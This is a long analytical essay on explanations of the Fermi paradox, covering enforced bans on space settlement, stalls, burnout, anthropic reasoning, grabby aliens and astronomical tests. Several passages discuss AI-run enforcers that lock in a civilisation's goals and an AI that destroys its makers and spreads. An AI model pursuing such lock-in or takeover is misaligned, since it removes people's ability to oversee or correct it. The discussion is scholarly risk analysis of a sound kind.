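An institution that had to last a billion years would need to be much safer from natural disasters than humanity is. Finnveden and colleagues cite Toby Ord's estimate that such disasters have about a one in 10,000 chance per century of wiping out humanity or causing a collapse without recovery. At that rate, an institution would last a million years on average, and it would have to be about 1,400 times safer to have an even chance of lasting a billion. An AI could well be much safer than we are, since it doesn't catch diseases and could run on nuclear power while dust blocked the Sun. It would still be sensible to keep copies on other worlds.

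Copies on the Moon or Mars would provide most of this protection, and if their design kept them from going any further, the civilisation would not have reached space in the relevant sense. But an institution that wanted to outlive the Earth and the Sun would eventually have to move. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that it might occupy a few neighbouring solar systems, close enough for messages to take only a few years. The institution would then have passed through the filter itself, and we would have to explain why it spread no further.

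Other civilisations give an enforcer another reason to leave its planet. Finnveden and colleagues think aliens are the most likely cause of an otherwise stable institution's downfall, because they might be stronger than the institution at first contact. An enforcer that wanted to remain dominant would therefore benefit from occupying the nearby stars before someone else did. One that cared only about the ban could ignore this threat, since the ban would still have succeeded if the enforcer perished with its planet. But it would have to be cautious enough to survive for a billion years without ever concluding that caution required a base at another star.

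### Why would every civilisation choose to stop?

Finnveden and colleagues argue that any civilisation with some fixed chance each year of entering a state it can't leave will eventually enter one. They also give reasons why people might try to create such a state. A dictator may want permanent power, and many groups may want to outlaw weapons that could end civilisation. Leaders may also fear that AI will speed up politics so much that they won't live out their natural lives unless they stabilise it.

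Rival states could use a jointly designed AI to enforce a compromise that none of them would trust the others to keep. A ban on settling space might be such a compromise, because the first state to settle the Solar System could gain a permanent advantage. But the states could equally agree to divide the stars between them and have the AI enforce that. *AGI and Lock-in* mainly argues that a society could become fixed in many different forms, depending on early events. If so, civilisations may well tend to end up with permanent goals, but there is no reason to think that nearly all of them would choose to stay at home.

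The technology also weakens one of the better motives for a ban. Hanson imagined a government that forbids colonies because it fears losing control of them. Finnveden and colleagues argue that each expedition could carry the same error-checked values, so distant colonies would keep the values of the original civilisation. A government with an AI reliable enough to enforce a permanent ban could probably trust the same AI to run its colonies.

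### Stalls that nobody imposes

The limit on technology that Corbet proposes would apply to every civilisation without anyone enforcing it. In his account, the galaxy contains a modest number of civilisations, somewhat more advanced than ours, that will never make another leap comparable to electricity. As signs that a slowdown may already have begun, he cites slower progress in computer chips, a decline in American energy use per person since 1979, and a study which found that scientific papers and patents are becoming less disruptive. He says a limit must come eventually even if this slowdown is temporary. That may be true, but the limit could easily come after civilisations learn to build starships, and his own figures for fusion rockets and laser-driven probes suggest that it would.

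Corbet's argument therefore also depends on civilisations losing interest in exploring. He expects them to weigh what they learn from each new encounter against the danger that their self-replicating probes will turn on them. After meeting perhaps a hundred civilisations at their own level, they would be bored enough to stop. His toy model assumes that 100,000 civilisations are spread evenly through the Galaxy's disc and have not already detected one another's stray radio signals. A front of probes moving at a thousandth of the speed of light would reach the hundredth civilisation, about 560 parsecs (1,800 light years) away, after about 1.85 million years. By then the probes would have explored about 0.1 per cent of the Galaxy.

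The model limits how far each civilisation explores, but it doesn't explain why nobody has come here. If a typical civilisation has a hundred neighbours within 1,800 light years, so does a typical star, including the Sun. Any of those neighbours could have reached us before it got bored. Even if the first one to explore told the others what it had found, so that they didn't need to explore, its own probes would have passed through the Solar System. Corbet says that an alien artefact here would disprove his hypothesis. The first civilisation in the Galaxy would also have had no neighbours to bore it, and he accepts that a civilisation with few neighbours would want to explore large volumes. His argument requires either that civilisations have enough neighbours or that none of them wants self-replicating probes, and he calls this requirement perhaps its weakest link.

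Wong and Bartlett (2022), in *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening*, expect growth itself to bring civilisations to a halt. They start from an equation that Bettencourt and colleagues devised for cities:

dN/dt = (Y/E)N^β − (R/E)N

N is the population, YN^β the resources it produces, R what it takes to maintain one person, and E what it takes to add one. For wages, patents and crime, β is about 1.2, so a city with twice the population has about 2.3 times as much of each. Whenever β is above 1, a growing population in the equation becomes infinite in a finite time. A real city would run out of resources first, unless an innovation changed the conditions and postponed the crisis. But the time until the next crisis is proportional to 1/N^(β−1), so with β at 1.2, a population a thousand times larger has a quarter as long.

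Wong and Bartlett suggest that the internet is turning the whole planet into one city of this kind. Eventually crises would come faster than anyone could innovate, and civilisation would collapse, which they call burnout. They say a civilisation could in theory keep up for ever if β is below 2 and it never misses an innovation. (This is true if the population grows by equal steps between crises. If it doubles each time, all the crises at β = 1.2 would arrive within eight times the first interval.) The alternative is a "homeostatic awakening", in which people understand where growth is leading soon enough to give it up. The civilisation doesn't spread in either case. As small precedents for an awakening, they mention the ban on chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, the moratorium on whaling, and the fall in the number of nuclear warheads from over 70,000 to under 14,000.

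Wong and Bartlett acknowledge that there is no evidence yet for their hypothesis. In *Why the Fermi paradox may not be well explained*, Jackson and Criado-Perez (2024) object that what is true of cities need not be true of civilisations. Wong and Bartlett's examples of collapse, Angkor, Babylon and Chichén Itzá, were local failures, and other societies took over their resources and knowledge. Growth also differs from place to place. For crime in Indian cities, the scaling exponent β is about 0.87, which is too low to produce runaway growth. Societies at an earlier point on the curve can learn from those ahead of them, and governments can act on research, including Wong and Bartlett's own. Jackson and Criado-Perez claim only that the chance of continued growth isn't negligible, not that it is the usual outcome. The objection is still serious, because the filter has to stop practically every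 civilisation.

Burnout, like any collapse that leaves survivors, also may not be permanent. Wong and Bartlett accept that the survivors, or another species, might build a new civilisation and start the cycle again, so each planet could get many chances. Nobody enforces an awakening, so every later generation would have to choose again to give up growth, and the selection Hanson describes would favour those who didn't. Even a civilisation of constant size might want the backups at other stars that Ivliev recommends, so giving up growth wouldn't necessarily keep it at home.

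## What our existence and our date can tell us

Humanity exists and has come close to leaving its planet 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang. Observers can exist only at places and times where nothing has yet prevented them, so nobody could have observed the opposite. This bias, which philosophers call observation selection, complicates using either fact as evidence about whatever stops civilisations.

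*Beyond Mediocrity* (2023) uses an urn containing an unknown share of white balls to illustrate the problem. If you draw one ball and it is white, then white balls probably aren't very rare. But suppose somebody else keeps drawing while you sleep and wakes you when the first white ball comes up. You were certain to see a white ball unless the urn had none, so you learn almost nothing about their share. If the white balls are planets that produce observers, it isn't obvious whether finding ourselves here is like drawing a ball or like being woken.

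### Two rules for counting observers

Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), we give a hypothesis more weight in proportion to the number of observers in our situation who would exist if it were true. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), we reason as if we were a random draw from all actual observers in some reference class, such as all humans or all observers at our stage of technology.

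Suppose two possible worlds start out equally likely. One has a single civilisation at our stage and the other has 1,000, all of the same size. Under SIA, our existence makes the crowded world 1,000 times as likely as the other, so its probability rises from 50 to about 99.9 per cent. Under SSA, with observers at our stage as the reference class, the two worlds remain equally likely, because every member of that class is at our stage in either world.

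Widening the class to include everybody who ever lives changes the result under SSA. Suppose the lone civilisation in the first world settles space and produces 1,000 times as many later observers, while something stops all 1,000 civilisations in the second world. A random observer then has about a one in 1,000 chance of being at our stage in the first world and is certain to be at it in the second, so SSA now also gives the second world a probability of about 99.9 per cent.

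*SIA and the two dimensional doomsday argument* notes that this resembles the Doomsday Argument, which infers from our early place in human history that there probably won't be vastly more humans after us. *Conflict between anthropic reasoning and observation* argues that, on reasonable assumptions about what civilisations can do, we should expect to belong to one that spans its galaxy, but we don't. Either almost no civilisations grow that large, for reasons nobody has identified, or there is a mistake in the reasoning.

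### Why the filter may be ahead

If SIA is right, most of the Great Filter probably lies in our future (Grace 2010, *SIA doomsday*). SIA favours an easier past, because more planets would then reach our stage, and as Hanson points out, an easier past means a harder future.

The effect can outweigh almost any prior opinion. *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument*, a post by Xu based on interviews with Carl Shulman, quotes Grace's example of someone who gives a one in a billion chance that half of the filter is ahead, and otherwise thinks that at most one factor of ten is ahead. On Hanson's total of 22 factors of ten, half the filter ahead means 11 behind us instead of at least 21, so at least 10¹⁰ times as many planets reach our stage. Multiplying this by the one in a billion prior gives odds of at least ten to one that half the filter is ahead.

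Xu also describes a simple model in which the chance that a star produces a civilisation at our stage, multiplied by the chance that such a civilisation expands, is about 10⁻¹⁰. If the first chance is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude from 10⁻¹⁰ to 1, there is a 10 per cent probability that it exceeds one in ten. SIA raises this probability to 90 per cent. If the first chance is that high, fewer than one civilisation in a billion expands. Xu points out that we would then have neighbours close enough to notice. SIA therefore increases the expected number of civilisations only up to the point where an empty-looking galaxy becomes very surprising.

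The self-indication assumption (SIA) counts heavily against life being extraordinarily rare, so adopting it would overturn the even odds that Sandberg, Drexler and Ord gave for our being alone in the Galaxy.

### Agents that wait, and AI that spreads

The only difference between the two worlds in the worked case could be when an agent acts. Suppose 1,000 planets in the Galaxy would produce civilisations if left alone. One possible agent destroys life before intelligence evolves, but misses one of these planets. Another stops each species only after it invents radio. The first agent leaves one civilisation at our stage and the second leaves 1,000, so SIA favours the second by 1,000 to one.

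Our existence at this date counts against settlers who take every world they reach and frightened hunters who attack any planet with oxygen in its air. It favours probes that respond to radio, powers that confine young civilisations, and machines that freeze a civilisation's technology. But it equally favours nuclear war, plague and any limit on technology that takes effect after our stage. Suppose someone thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that civilisations are very rare, an 8 per cent chance that they are common but stop without an agent, and a 2 per cent chance that they are common and an agent stops them. SIA almost eliminates the first possibility and raises the other two to about 80 and 20 per cent. An agent is then ten times as likely as before, but still only a quarter as likely as civilisations stopping without one.

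Grace made an exception for an AI that destroys its makers and then spreads visibly. If such an AI were in our future, the filter would be behind us, which is improbable under SIA. Suppose there is initially a 20 per cent chance that an AI takes over and spreads, a 70 per cent chance that humanity spreads, and a 10 per cent chance that a late filter with no visible trace stops us. Suppose also that there are 1,000 civilisations at our stage if the filter is late, and only one in each of the other two cases. Under SIA, we weight each case by its number of civilisations, so the probability of the late filter rises to about 99 per cent and that of the AI falls to about 0.2 per cent.

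That is hardly reassuring, because the chance that humanity spreads has fallen by the same factor, to 0.7 per cent. The exception also doesn't cover an AI that dies with its makers, doesn't spread into space or expands too quietly to notice, because any of these could be the late filter.

### Dates and reference classes

The post *SIA won't doom you* objects that Grace's argument leaves out the date. We know roughly how old the Galaxy is, so SIA should count only civilisations that reach our stage at about this time. If gamma-ray bursts held life back until recently, as Annis suggests, a thousand civilisations could be reaching our stage across the Galaxy now, and none would have had time to spread. SIA would favour that world too, even though it has no late filter. Grace's conclusion needs the further assumption that many civilisations now would mean many a few million years ago. This assumption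 isn't part of SIA, though it is plausible because evolution on separate planets has no obvious reason to be synchronised.

SSA has the problem that nobody knows which reference class to use. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, offer a solution that combines our existence with random sampling. They imagine a reasoner called Alice and define her by everything she remembers, so that each observer has only a tiny chance ε of being exactly her. If there are M observers, the chance that Alice exists is about εM, and the chance that a random draw then picks her is 1/M. The product is

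εM × (1/M) = ε

which is the same for any M of at least one. Alice's existence therefore counts only against universes that would probably have had no observers at all. If there are N suitable places for life, she can infer that the chance of observers arising at each is probably not far below 1/N.

Without the sampling term, the calculation behaves much like SIA. Brewer and colleagues show that if Alice starts by treating every order of magnitude for the chance of life as equally likely, she could then conclude with 99.9 per cent confidence that life arises on more than one suitable planet in 1,000. She could do this from a prison cell, without ever having studied a planet. They reasonably regard this as a reason to keep the sampling term.

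Keeping it removes Grace's argument but leaves other reasons to expect a late filter. Brewer and colleagues say the choice of reference class makes no difference if the class is large enough for the question. If the question is how many observers live after our stage, the class must include those observers. Alice's evidence then favours worlds where a large share of all observers live at her stage. This is the Doomsday Argument, and Brewer and colleagues accept a version of it. *Katja Grace waxes Meteuphoric* (2015) quotes the abstract of Grace's thesis, which compared three rules and found that all of them can raise the estimated risk of extinction, although SSA gives different results for some parameters.

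The argument works best if the agents are few or unconscious, because conscious agents are observers too. If the agents confining 1,000 civilisations had 1,000 times as many conscious minds as those civilisations, a random observer would probably be one of the agents. SSA with a reference class of all observers would then not favour this world over one in which a single civilisation settled space.

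### Presumptuous philosophers and simulated people

The usual objection to SIA itself is Nick Bostrom's Presumptuous Philosopher thought experiment. Physicists have narrowed the search for a final theory to two candidates. The first implies that there are a trillion trillion observers, and the second implies a trillion trillion trillion. The physicists are about to run a simple experiment to decide between the theories, but a philosopher who accepts SIA tells them not to bother, because the second is already a trillion times as likely.

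Applied to aliens, SIA can settle engineering questions in the same way. Xu quotes a case from Olson and Ord in which someone hears two equally convincing lectures and can't decide whether civilisations can expand at 0.1 or 0.9 of the speed of light. Slower expansion leaves room for about 1,000 times as many civilisations at our stage today, so SIA makes the slow speed 99.9 per cent certain, even though no one has tested the technology. Defenders of SIA can accept such results because they are surprising but not contradictory. Still, the results are a good reason not to base a forecast of humanity's future on SIA alone.

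SIA also needs adjusting if the universe is infinite. There would then be infinitely many civilisations at our stage whether life arose once per star or once per billion galaxies, so counting them would favour neither possibility. To keep Grace's argument, one would have to compare the density of civilisations instead of their number, which is a different rule.

Xu's main objection accepts SIA but disputes Grace's assumption that observers in our position live only on planets that nobody has yet settled. A civilisation that expanded could use a small part of its resources to simulate people with experiences like ours. Xu supposes that a galaxy where this happened would contain a trillion times as many such people as a galaxy full of civilisations that never expand. SIA would then favour expansion and simulation by a trillion to one. Even if someone thought there was only a one in a million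 chance that simulated people are conscious, the odds would still be a million to one.

On this view, SIA implies that we are probably simulated, and we can infer little from it about the filter in the world outside the simulation. I think this undermines Grace's conclusion for anyone who thinks conscious simulations are at all likely. Someone who rejects this objection because it rests on a huge number of hypothetical observers has reason to be suspicious of Grace's argument too.

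### Do survivors underestimate danger?

Observation selection also affects what the Earth's past can tell us. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue that survivors systematically underestimate the probability of disasters that could have prevented them from existing. In their example, a supervolcanic eruption has a 50 per cent chance of happening in a given period, and observers have a 10 per cent chance of surviving it.

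Out of 1,000 such planets, 500 have no eruption and another 50 have one and survive it. Of the 550 surviving planets, 50, or about 9 per cent, have an eruption in their past. An observer who took this as the true rate would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. The error grows with the lethality of the disaster, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have no confidence in historical estimates of events nobody could survive.

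Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that this overlooks the evidence from survival itself. Suppose we don't know whether the chance of an eruption is 10 or 50 per cent. For every 1,000 planets, we would expect:

| | 10% chance of eruption | 50% chance of eruption |
|---|---|---|
| No eruption | 900 | 500 |
| Eruption, observers survive | 10 | 50 |
| Eruption, no survivors | 90 | 450 |
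| Share of survivors with no eruption | 98.9% | 90.9% |

Among survivors, a past without eruptions is only about 1.09 times as likely if eruptions are rare as if they are common. But survival is about 1.65 times as likely if they are rare. Multiplying the two gives 1.8, the same ratio of 900 to 500 that we would use if our existence did not depend on eruptions. Thomas argues that the two effects cancel in general, and that the historical record is therefore a reliable guide.

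To support this, Thomas imagines a Martian who is in no danger from the Earth's volcanoes and learns their history. She should take the record at face value, and he argues that a person on Earth with the same information should too. The argument is persuasive, but it depends on counting our survival as evidence. Under SIA our survival does count, because safer planets produce more survivors. Under SSA it doesn't if the reference class contains only survivors and there are so many planets that some were bound to survive, so in that case the anthropic shadow remains.

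Widening the class to include people who lived before the eruption would restore some of the evidence from survival. But for disasters hundreds of millions of years ago, there were no people on Earth to include, so the disagreement is hardest to settle for the period that matters when we ask about ancient attackers.

### Is the Earth's quiet record evidence against attackers?

Suppose hostile machines attack a planet like ours with a chance of either 0.1 or 1 per cent per million years, and every attack ends all life. The Earth would have about a 67 per cent chance of lasting 400 million years at the lower rate, but less than 2 per cent at the higher. If the Earth's survival counts as evidence, it favours the lower rate by about 37 to one. It may not count, because anyone able to ask the question must live on a planet that escaped, and in that case it gives us no reason to favour either rate.

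Failed attacks would be evidence on either view, because survivors could find the traces, but a record without them is not very informative. At the higher rate, if one attack in ten failed to end life, about 67 per cent of surviving planets would still have no failed attack in 400 million years. Under SIA, the Earth's record is good evidence against frequent early attacks, but under the narrow form of SSA it is much weaker evidence. SIA also favours agents that wait until civilisations reach our stage, which is consistent with its use of the Earth's record against early attackers.

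Our date in cosmic history offers another test. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* proposes a limit on the frequency of cosmic catastrophes that avoids the survivors' bias, and Thomas describes the method as modelling when habitable planets form. The method can also be applied to an agent that takes over regions permanently, because the longer a region has existed, the less likely it is to have remained free. If each region had an even chance of being taken over in every billion years, a planet that formed five billion years before the Earth would have been 32 times as likely as the Earth to produce observers before its region was taken over. We should then expect to live much earlier. This wasn't impossible, since *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* cites small planets around a star about 11 billion years old.

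Such takeovers therefore can't have been common for long, or we would probably have appeared earlier. But there is also an argument that if they never happened, we ought to have appeared much later.

### Grabby aliens

Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) note in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* that about 95 per cent of stars last longer than the Sun, some about 2,000 times as long. If intelligence requires several hard steps, a planet's chance of producing it rises as a power of the time available. With six steps, ten times as much time gives a million times the chance. Almost all advanced life should then appear on long-lived planets in the distant future. Hanson and colleagues calculate that more than 99 per cent of it should come after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years.

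A three-parameter model explains our early date by proposing a deadline for civilisations like ours to appear. In this model, some civilisations are "grabby", meaning they expand at a common speed, visibly change the regions they control, and last until another grabby civilisation displaces them. They also prevent civilisations like ours from appearing inside those regions. Once they fill the universe, no new civilisation can arise and see an empty sky as we do, so any civilisation that sees one must be early.

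The first is the power n, which describes how quickly the chance of a grabby civilisation rises with time. Hanson and colleagues estimate it from the Earth's timeline. Life appeared after about 0.4 billion years, and the Earth will remain habitable for complex life for about another 1.1 billion. If there were e hard steps in a window of 5.4 billion years, each of these intervals should last about 5.4/(e + 1) billion years. The 1.1 billion years imply that e is about 4, and the 0.4 billion years imply that it is about 12.5. They use 6 as a middle value for n and treat 3 to 12 as plausible.

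The second parameter is a timescale that sets how often grabby civilisations arise. Hanson and colleagues estimate it by assuming that our date is typical of the dates at which such civilisations begin. They say this assumption would be reasonable even if humanity never expanded. Similarly, someone on a strange planet who can tell how high they could jump can infer something about its gravity without jumping.

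The third parameter, the speed of expansion, is inferred from the fact that we see no grabby civilisations in the sky. In the model, they control a third to a half of the universe by the time a typical new one begins. If they expanded slowly, many of their regions would look larger to us than the full Moon. If they expand at nearly the speed of light, they would already have reached us from most of the places where we could see them. Hanson and colleagues therefore infer that they expand at more than half the speed of light.

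With these estimates, grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe, and each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. If our descendants expand too, they would probably meet one in 200 million to two billion years. In one scenario, with n at 6 and expansion at half the speed of light, a quarter of grabby civilisations meet a neighbour within about 490 million years and three quarters within 2.2 billion. With n at 12 and expansion at three quarters of the speed of light, these times fall to about 190 million and 880 million years.

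### Expansion as an agent

Grabby aliens are an unusual kind of outside agent. They have goals, and their expansion keeps later civilisations from reaching space, usually by preventing them from existing. Like Berezin's settlers, they need not intend this. The replacement objection doesn't apply to them, because in the model they do spread and would be conspicuous to anyone who could see them in time.

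Grabby civilisations explain our date in this model, but they aren't the reason our own Galaxy is empty. They are so rare that only about one galaxy in a million produces one, and none has reached our part of the universe yet. The emptiness is still mostly due to the early filter.

The model also bears on agents that might stop civilisations at our stage. Let R be the number of quiet civilisations, which never expand, for each grabby one. With n at 6, Hanson and colleagues find that R must be more than about 10,000 before we should expect even one other civilisation ever to have existed in our Galaxy. R must exceed ten million before we should expect one to be active now, even if quiet civilisations last a million years. If a thousand civilisations failed for each one that expanded, we should therefore expect no earlier civilisation in our Galaxy, and so none here that a late agent could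 have stopped.

Hanson and colleagues note that SIA favours values of R in proportion to their size. This is Grace's argument applied to their model. If R is ten million, each civilisation at our stage has a one in ten million chance of becoming grabby, so humanity should expect something to stop it from doing so.

### What could be wrong with the model

The puzzle about our date depends on hard steps and on life being possible around small, long-lived stars. If Mills and colleagues are right that intelligence appears soon after a planet's environment permits it, extra billions of years don't raise the chance in the way the model requires. Small stars may also be poor hosts, because they flare or because their planets keep one side facing them. Hanson and colleagues reply that this assumes intelligence can evolve only in Earth-like conditions, whereas ocean worlds might avoid most of these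 problems. Brewer and colleagues conclude from our location around a larger star that life around small stars may be uncommon. If it is uncommon enough, we aren't early, and we don't need a deadline to explain our date.

Another doubtful assumption is that expansion changes how a region looks. Ivliev accepts that the model limits how densely expanding civilisations can be packed, but his network of small probes would violate this assumption. Hanson and colleagues consider a similar possibility, that the changes are too subtle for us to have noticed. In that case, the empty sky would no longer show that expansion is fast, and astronomers could look for faint circular borders. The deadline would still hold only if quiet expansion prevented new civilisations from arising, and small machines that used few resources might not prevent this.

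A simpler model leads to a similar picture without hard steps. In *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, expanding "infections" start at a constant rate λ per galaxy and make the places they reach unable to produce observers. If observers arise in proportion to the same rate, their number today is proportional to

λe^(−kλ)

where k depends on the speed and duration of expansion, and e^(−kλ) is the fraction of the universe still free. The number is greatest when kλ = 1, at which point about 63 per cent of the universe is already full. SIA therefore favours a partly filled universe, close to what Hanson and colleagues find by another route. However, SSA gives little reason to prefer this to a universe that is almost empty or almost full, as long as some observers remain. The agreement also depends on treating the speed as known. Olson and Ord's example shows that SIA by itself favours slow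 expansion, whereas Hanson and colleagues infer fast expansion from the empty sky.

The computer scientist Aaronson, in *Once we can see them, it's too late*, found the model persuasive but said it leaves open why we are outside the regions of grabby civilisations. If such civilisations are going to fill the universe, there will probably be trillions of times as many conscious experiences inside those regions as outside, which makes our position strange. He reports that Hanson takes our position as a brute fact and explains the other observations from there. Someone who applies SSA to all observers can't do that, and should conclude either that such civilisations will never fill the universe or that whatever fills it will contain few conscious minds.

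## Which observations would tell the explanations apart

Reasoning from our own existence depends on disputed rules for counting observers. Evidence from other planets and stars is easier to interpret, if the explanations make different predictions. The table shows what astronomers should find if each explanation accounts for nearly all of the filter. A dead technosignature is a trace of technology that outlasts its makers, such as a polluted atmosphere.

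| Explanation | Biosignatures | Living technosignatures | Dead technosignatures | Artefacts in the Solar System | Large-scale engineering | Same predictions as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare life | Almost none | None | None | None | None | No other row |
| Self-destruction | Common | Few and brief | Common until they fade | None | None | Home-built AI that dies |
| Home-built AI that dies | Common | Few and brief | Common until they fade | None | None | Self-destruction |
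| Home-built AI that spreads | Common where it hasn't arrived | From machines only | Some | Likely | Conspicuous, unless the AI is quiet | Deadly probes, if it is quiet |
| Deadly probes | Common, if the probes wait for radio | Few and brief | Common until they fade | Small working probes | None | Dark forest, if the hunters use probes |
| Dark forest | Common, if the hunters wait for radio | Hidden | Common until they fade | Possible | None | Deadly probes, if the hunters use probes |
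| Confinement | Common | Common, each at its home star | Few | Small working guards | None | Permanent stall, except for artefacts |
| Permanent stall | Common | Common, each at its home star | Few | None | None | Confinement, except for artefacts |

Self-destruction and an AI that dies with its makers have identical rows because a planet that lost its people in a nuclear war would look the same through a telescope whether its generals or an AI had started the war. Confinement and a permanent stall both leave a civilisation alive at home, so we could distinguish them from Earth only by detecting guards. Finding life on other planets would count against the explanation in the first row, but would do little by itself to distinguish the other seven.

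### Why life on Mars would be bad news

Mars is the nearest place to look for a second origin of life. In *Where Are They?*, Bostrom (2008) hoped that probes would find it sterile. If life began independently on two planets of the same star, he argued, it must have begun millions of times across the Galaxy. The origin of life would then be a poor candidate for the Great Filter, which would be more likely to lie ahead of us. He thought fossil bacteria would be bad news and a fossil vertebrate much worse, because complex life would show that many later steps in evolution are easy too.

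Suppose someone gives a 60 per cent probability that the main barrier is the origin of life, 30 per cent that it lies between simple life and humanity, and 10 per cent that it is still ahead of us. Finding microbes that arose independently on Mars would practically rule out the origin of life as the barrier, so the chance that the barrier is ahead would rise to 25 per cent. Finding a fossil vertebrate there would also show that most of the steps between microbes and humans are easy. If that cut the probability of a barrier between simple life and humanity from 30 per cent to 3, the chance that the barrier is ahead would be about 77 per cent.

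Finding only microbes would leave room for hope, because the filter could still be the evolution of complex cells. Bostrom considers this an excellent candidate, since simple cells took some 1.8 billion years to produce complex ones and seem to have done so only once. An agent is also just one of several possible late filters, so only part of the increase in their probability would apply to it. If it accounted for a fifth of the original 10 per cent, microbes on Mars would raise its probability from 2 to 5 per cent.

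The effect on the estimates of Sandberg, Drexler and Ord would be much larger, because most of the low rates they allow for the origin of life would make a second origin on a neighbouring planet extremely unlikely. If early Mars counts as a suitable planet, independent life there would cut their 38 per cent chance that we are alone in the observable universe to less than one in ten thousand. The drop is so large partly because their model gives intelligence at least one chance in a thousand of evolving on a planet with life. Someone who believes in several very hard steps after the first cell would change their estimate much less.

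Mars is valuable evidence about how easily life begins because, unlike the Earth, it is a planet we could have found lifeless. But the argument requires that life on Mars began independently of ours. Pieces of Mars have landed on Earth as meteorites, so life might have spread from one planet to the other. In that case Martian fossils would show that life can travel between neighbouring planets, but not that it begins easily.

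### The spotted rock in Jezero Crater

In July 2024 NASA's Perseverance rover drilled a core from a mudstone in Jezero Crater, where a river flowed into a lake more than three billion years ago. *Redox-driven mineral and organic associations in Jezero Crater, Mars* (Hurowitz, Tice and colleagues, 2025) reports organic carbon in the mudstone, along with specks 0.1 to 0.2 millimetres across and larger pale spots with dark rims. The specks and spots probably contain vivianite, an iron phosphate, and greigite, an iron sulphide.

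The organic carbon appears to have taken part in the low-temperature reactions that formed these minerals after the mud settled. On Earth, microbes that digest buried organic matter leave similar spots. But chemical reactions without life might also explain these minerals, and Hurowitz and colleagues concluded that only laboratories on Earth could make the measurements needed to decide. They described a potential biosignature, which justifies further investigation but is not yet a discovery of life.

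A later study confirmed that the formation contains large, tangled networks of carbon atoms (Thompson, *NASA Mars rover finds record-breaking trove of organic molecules*, June 2026). Such material can form with or without life, according to SciTechDaily's *Perseverance Finds Organic Carbon Preserved Just Beneath the Martian Surface*, so it is good evidence that the ingredients for life were there but weak evidence that anything was alive.

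The core is still sealed inside the rover. Brown (2026) reports in *The programme to return Perseverance's rock samples from Mars was cancelled* that the US Congress ended the return programme in January 2026. By October, NASA was considering cheaper ways to fetch the samples but had not announced a plan, according to CP24's *NASA may already have proof life once existed on another planet* (2026). China expects to launch its Tianwen-3 mission in 2028 and bring back different rocks from Mars in 2031.

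Even with the core in a laboratory, the answer might take years. Allan Hills 84001, a Martian meteorite found in Antarctica in 1984, seemed to contain traces of ancient life until other teams showed that geological processes could produce them. IT之家's *NASA 毅力号发现潜在生物特征样本，然而火星样本返回计划早已取消* says planetary scientists have learned from this case. Proving that Martian life arose independently of life on Earth would be harder still. Biologists could compare a living Martian microbe's genes with ours, but a rock more than three billion years old is very unlikely to preserve any genes. The Jezero core could therefore show that Mars once had life and still leave Bostrom's argument undecided.

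### Living planets without technology

A large space telescope could examine the atmospheres of dozens of planets around other stars. Haqq-Misra, Kopparapu and Schwieterman (2020), in *Observational Constraints on the Great Filter*, worked out how the results would move the filter. The survey would look for biosignatures, such as oxygen together with methane, and then for technosignatures on the same planets, such as industrial gases or waste heat. If a fraction η of planets has a detectable feature, the number that astronomers must examine to have a probability c of finding at least one is

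N = log(1 − c) / log(1 − η)

For c at 95 per cent and η at 5 per cent, N is about 60. LUVOIR, a proposed but unbuilt telescope with a 15-metre mirror, could have studied roughly that many rocky planets in habitable zones. Finding no life on any of them would imply, with 95 per cent confidence, that at most about 5 per cent of such planets have detectable life. HabEx, a smaller unbuilt design, could have studied about ten, and finding no life on those would give a weaker limit of 26 per cent.

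Even the stricter limit would be weak evidence that life is rare. If the Galaxy has ten billion suitable planets, 5 per cent of them is 500 million, and life on far fewer than that would still require a strong later filter. One convincing detection of life would be more informative than 60 failures to detect it.

Haqq-Misra and colleagues considered four combinations of life and technology and estimated how many planets a survey would need to establish each one with 95 per cent confidence.

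| What the survey finds | Planets needed | Where Haqq-Misra and colleagues place the filter | Explanations that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life common, technology common | About 50 | Behind us, or nowhere | Confinement, permanent stall |
| Life common, technology absent | About 100 | In our recent past or immediate future | Hard steps to intelligence, self-destruction, home-built AI that dies, deadly probes, dark forest |
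| Life rare, but usually with technology | About 300 | Behind us, at the origin of life | Rare life, perhaps with one civilisation that has spread |
| Life rare, technology absent | About 3,000 | Behind us, possibly with another ahead | Rare life |

Whether a galaxy full of technology would be good news depends on what the filter is thought to stop. Haqq-Misra and colleagues mostly ask whether a civilisation that uses a lot of energy can become sustainable, and many living examples would show that it can. But if civilisations were common and long-lived, and none had reached us, something would have to be keeping them at home. Confinement and a permanent stall both predict this pattern. The discovery would be reassuring about our chances of surviving nuclear war, but worrying about our chances of reaching other stars.

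Finding life but no technology would be harder to interpret, because an evolutionary step that almost no planet gets past would look the same as an agent that kills every civilisation. Oxygen levels could help locate such a step. If most living planets had only simple life that had barely changed the air, the barrier would probably lie between the origin of life and a complex biosphere. If most had plenty of oxygen but none had technology, the barrier would probably come later. However, an agent that attacked every planet with oxygen in its air would also leave only planets with simple life, so this test couldn't rule out an agent.

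Haqq-Misra and colleagues calculate that if the survey found neither life nor technology on 60 planets, at most 64 per cent of inhabited planets would have detectable technology. That doesn't follow, because they treat 5 per cent of the 60 planets, or three, as inhabited when 5 per cent is only an upper limit. The true number could be zero, and a survey that has found no inhabited planets provides no evidence about what share of them develop technology.

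### Dead civilisations are harder to find than living ones

To tell whether an agent destroys civilisations or confines them, we would need to know whether the civilisations are dead. Their pollution might provide evidence. Carbon tetrafluoride, an industrial gas, survives for roughly 50,000 years in the Earth's atmosphere, much longer than most traces of industry. If the Galaxy produces one civilisation a century, as Garrett's figures imply, and each one soon dies, about 500 planets would carry the gas at any one time. If a billion planets are worth examining, that is one in two million, and a survey would have to cover about six million to have a 95 per cent chance of including one.

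Civilisations that survive at home would be much easier to find. At the same rate of one a century, if each lasted a billion years, there would be ten million now, or one for every hundred of the billion planets. A survey of 300 planets would then have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. So astronomers might be able to test confinement and a permanent stall this century, at least if the civilisations are common and still use detectable technology.

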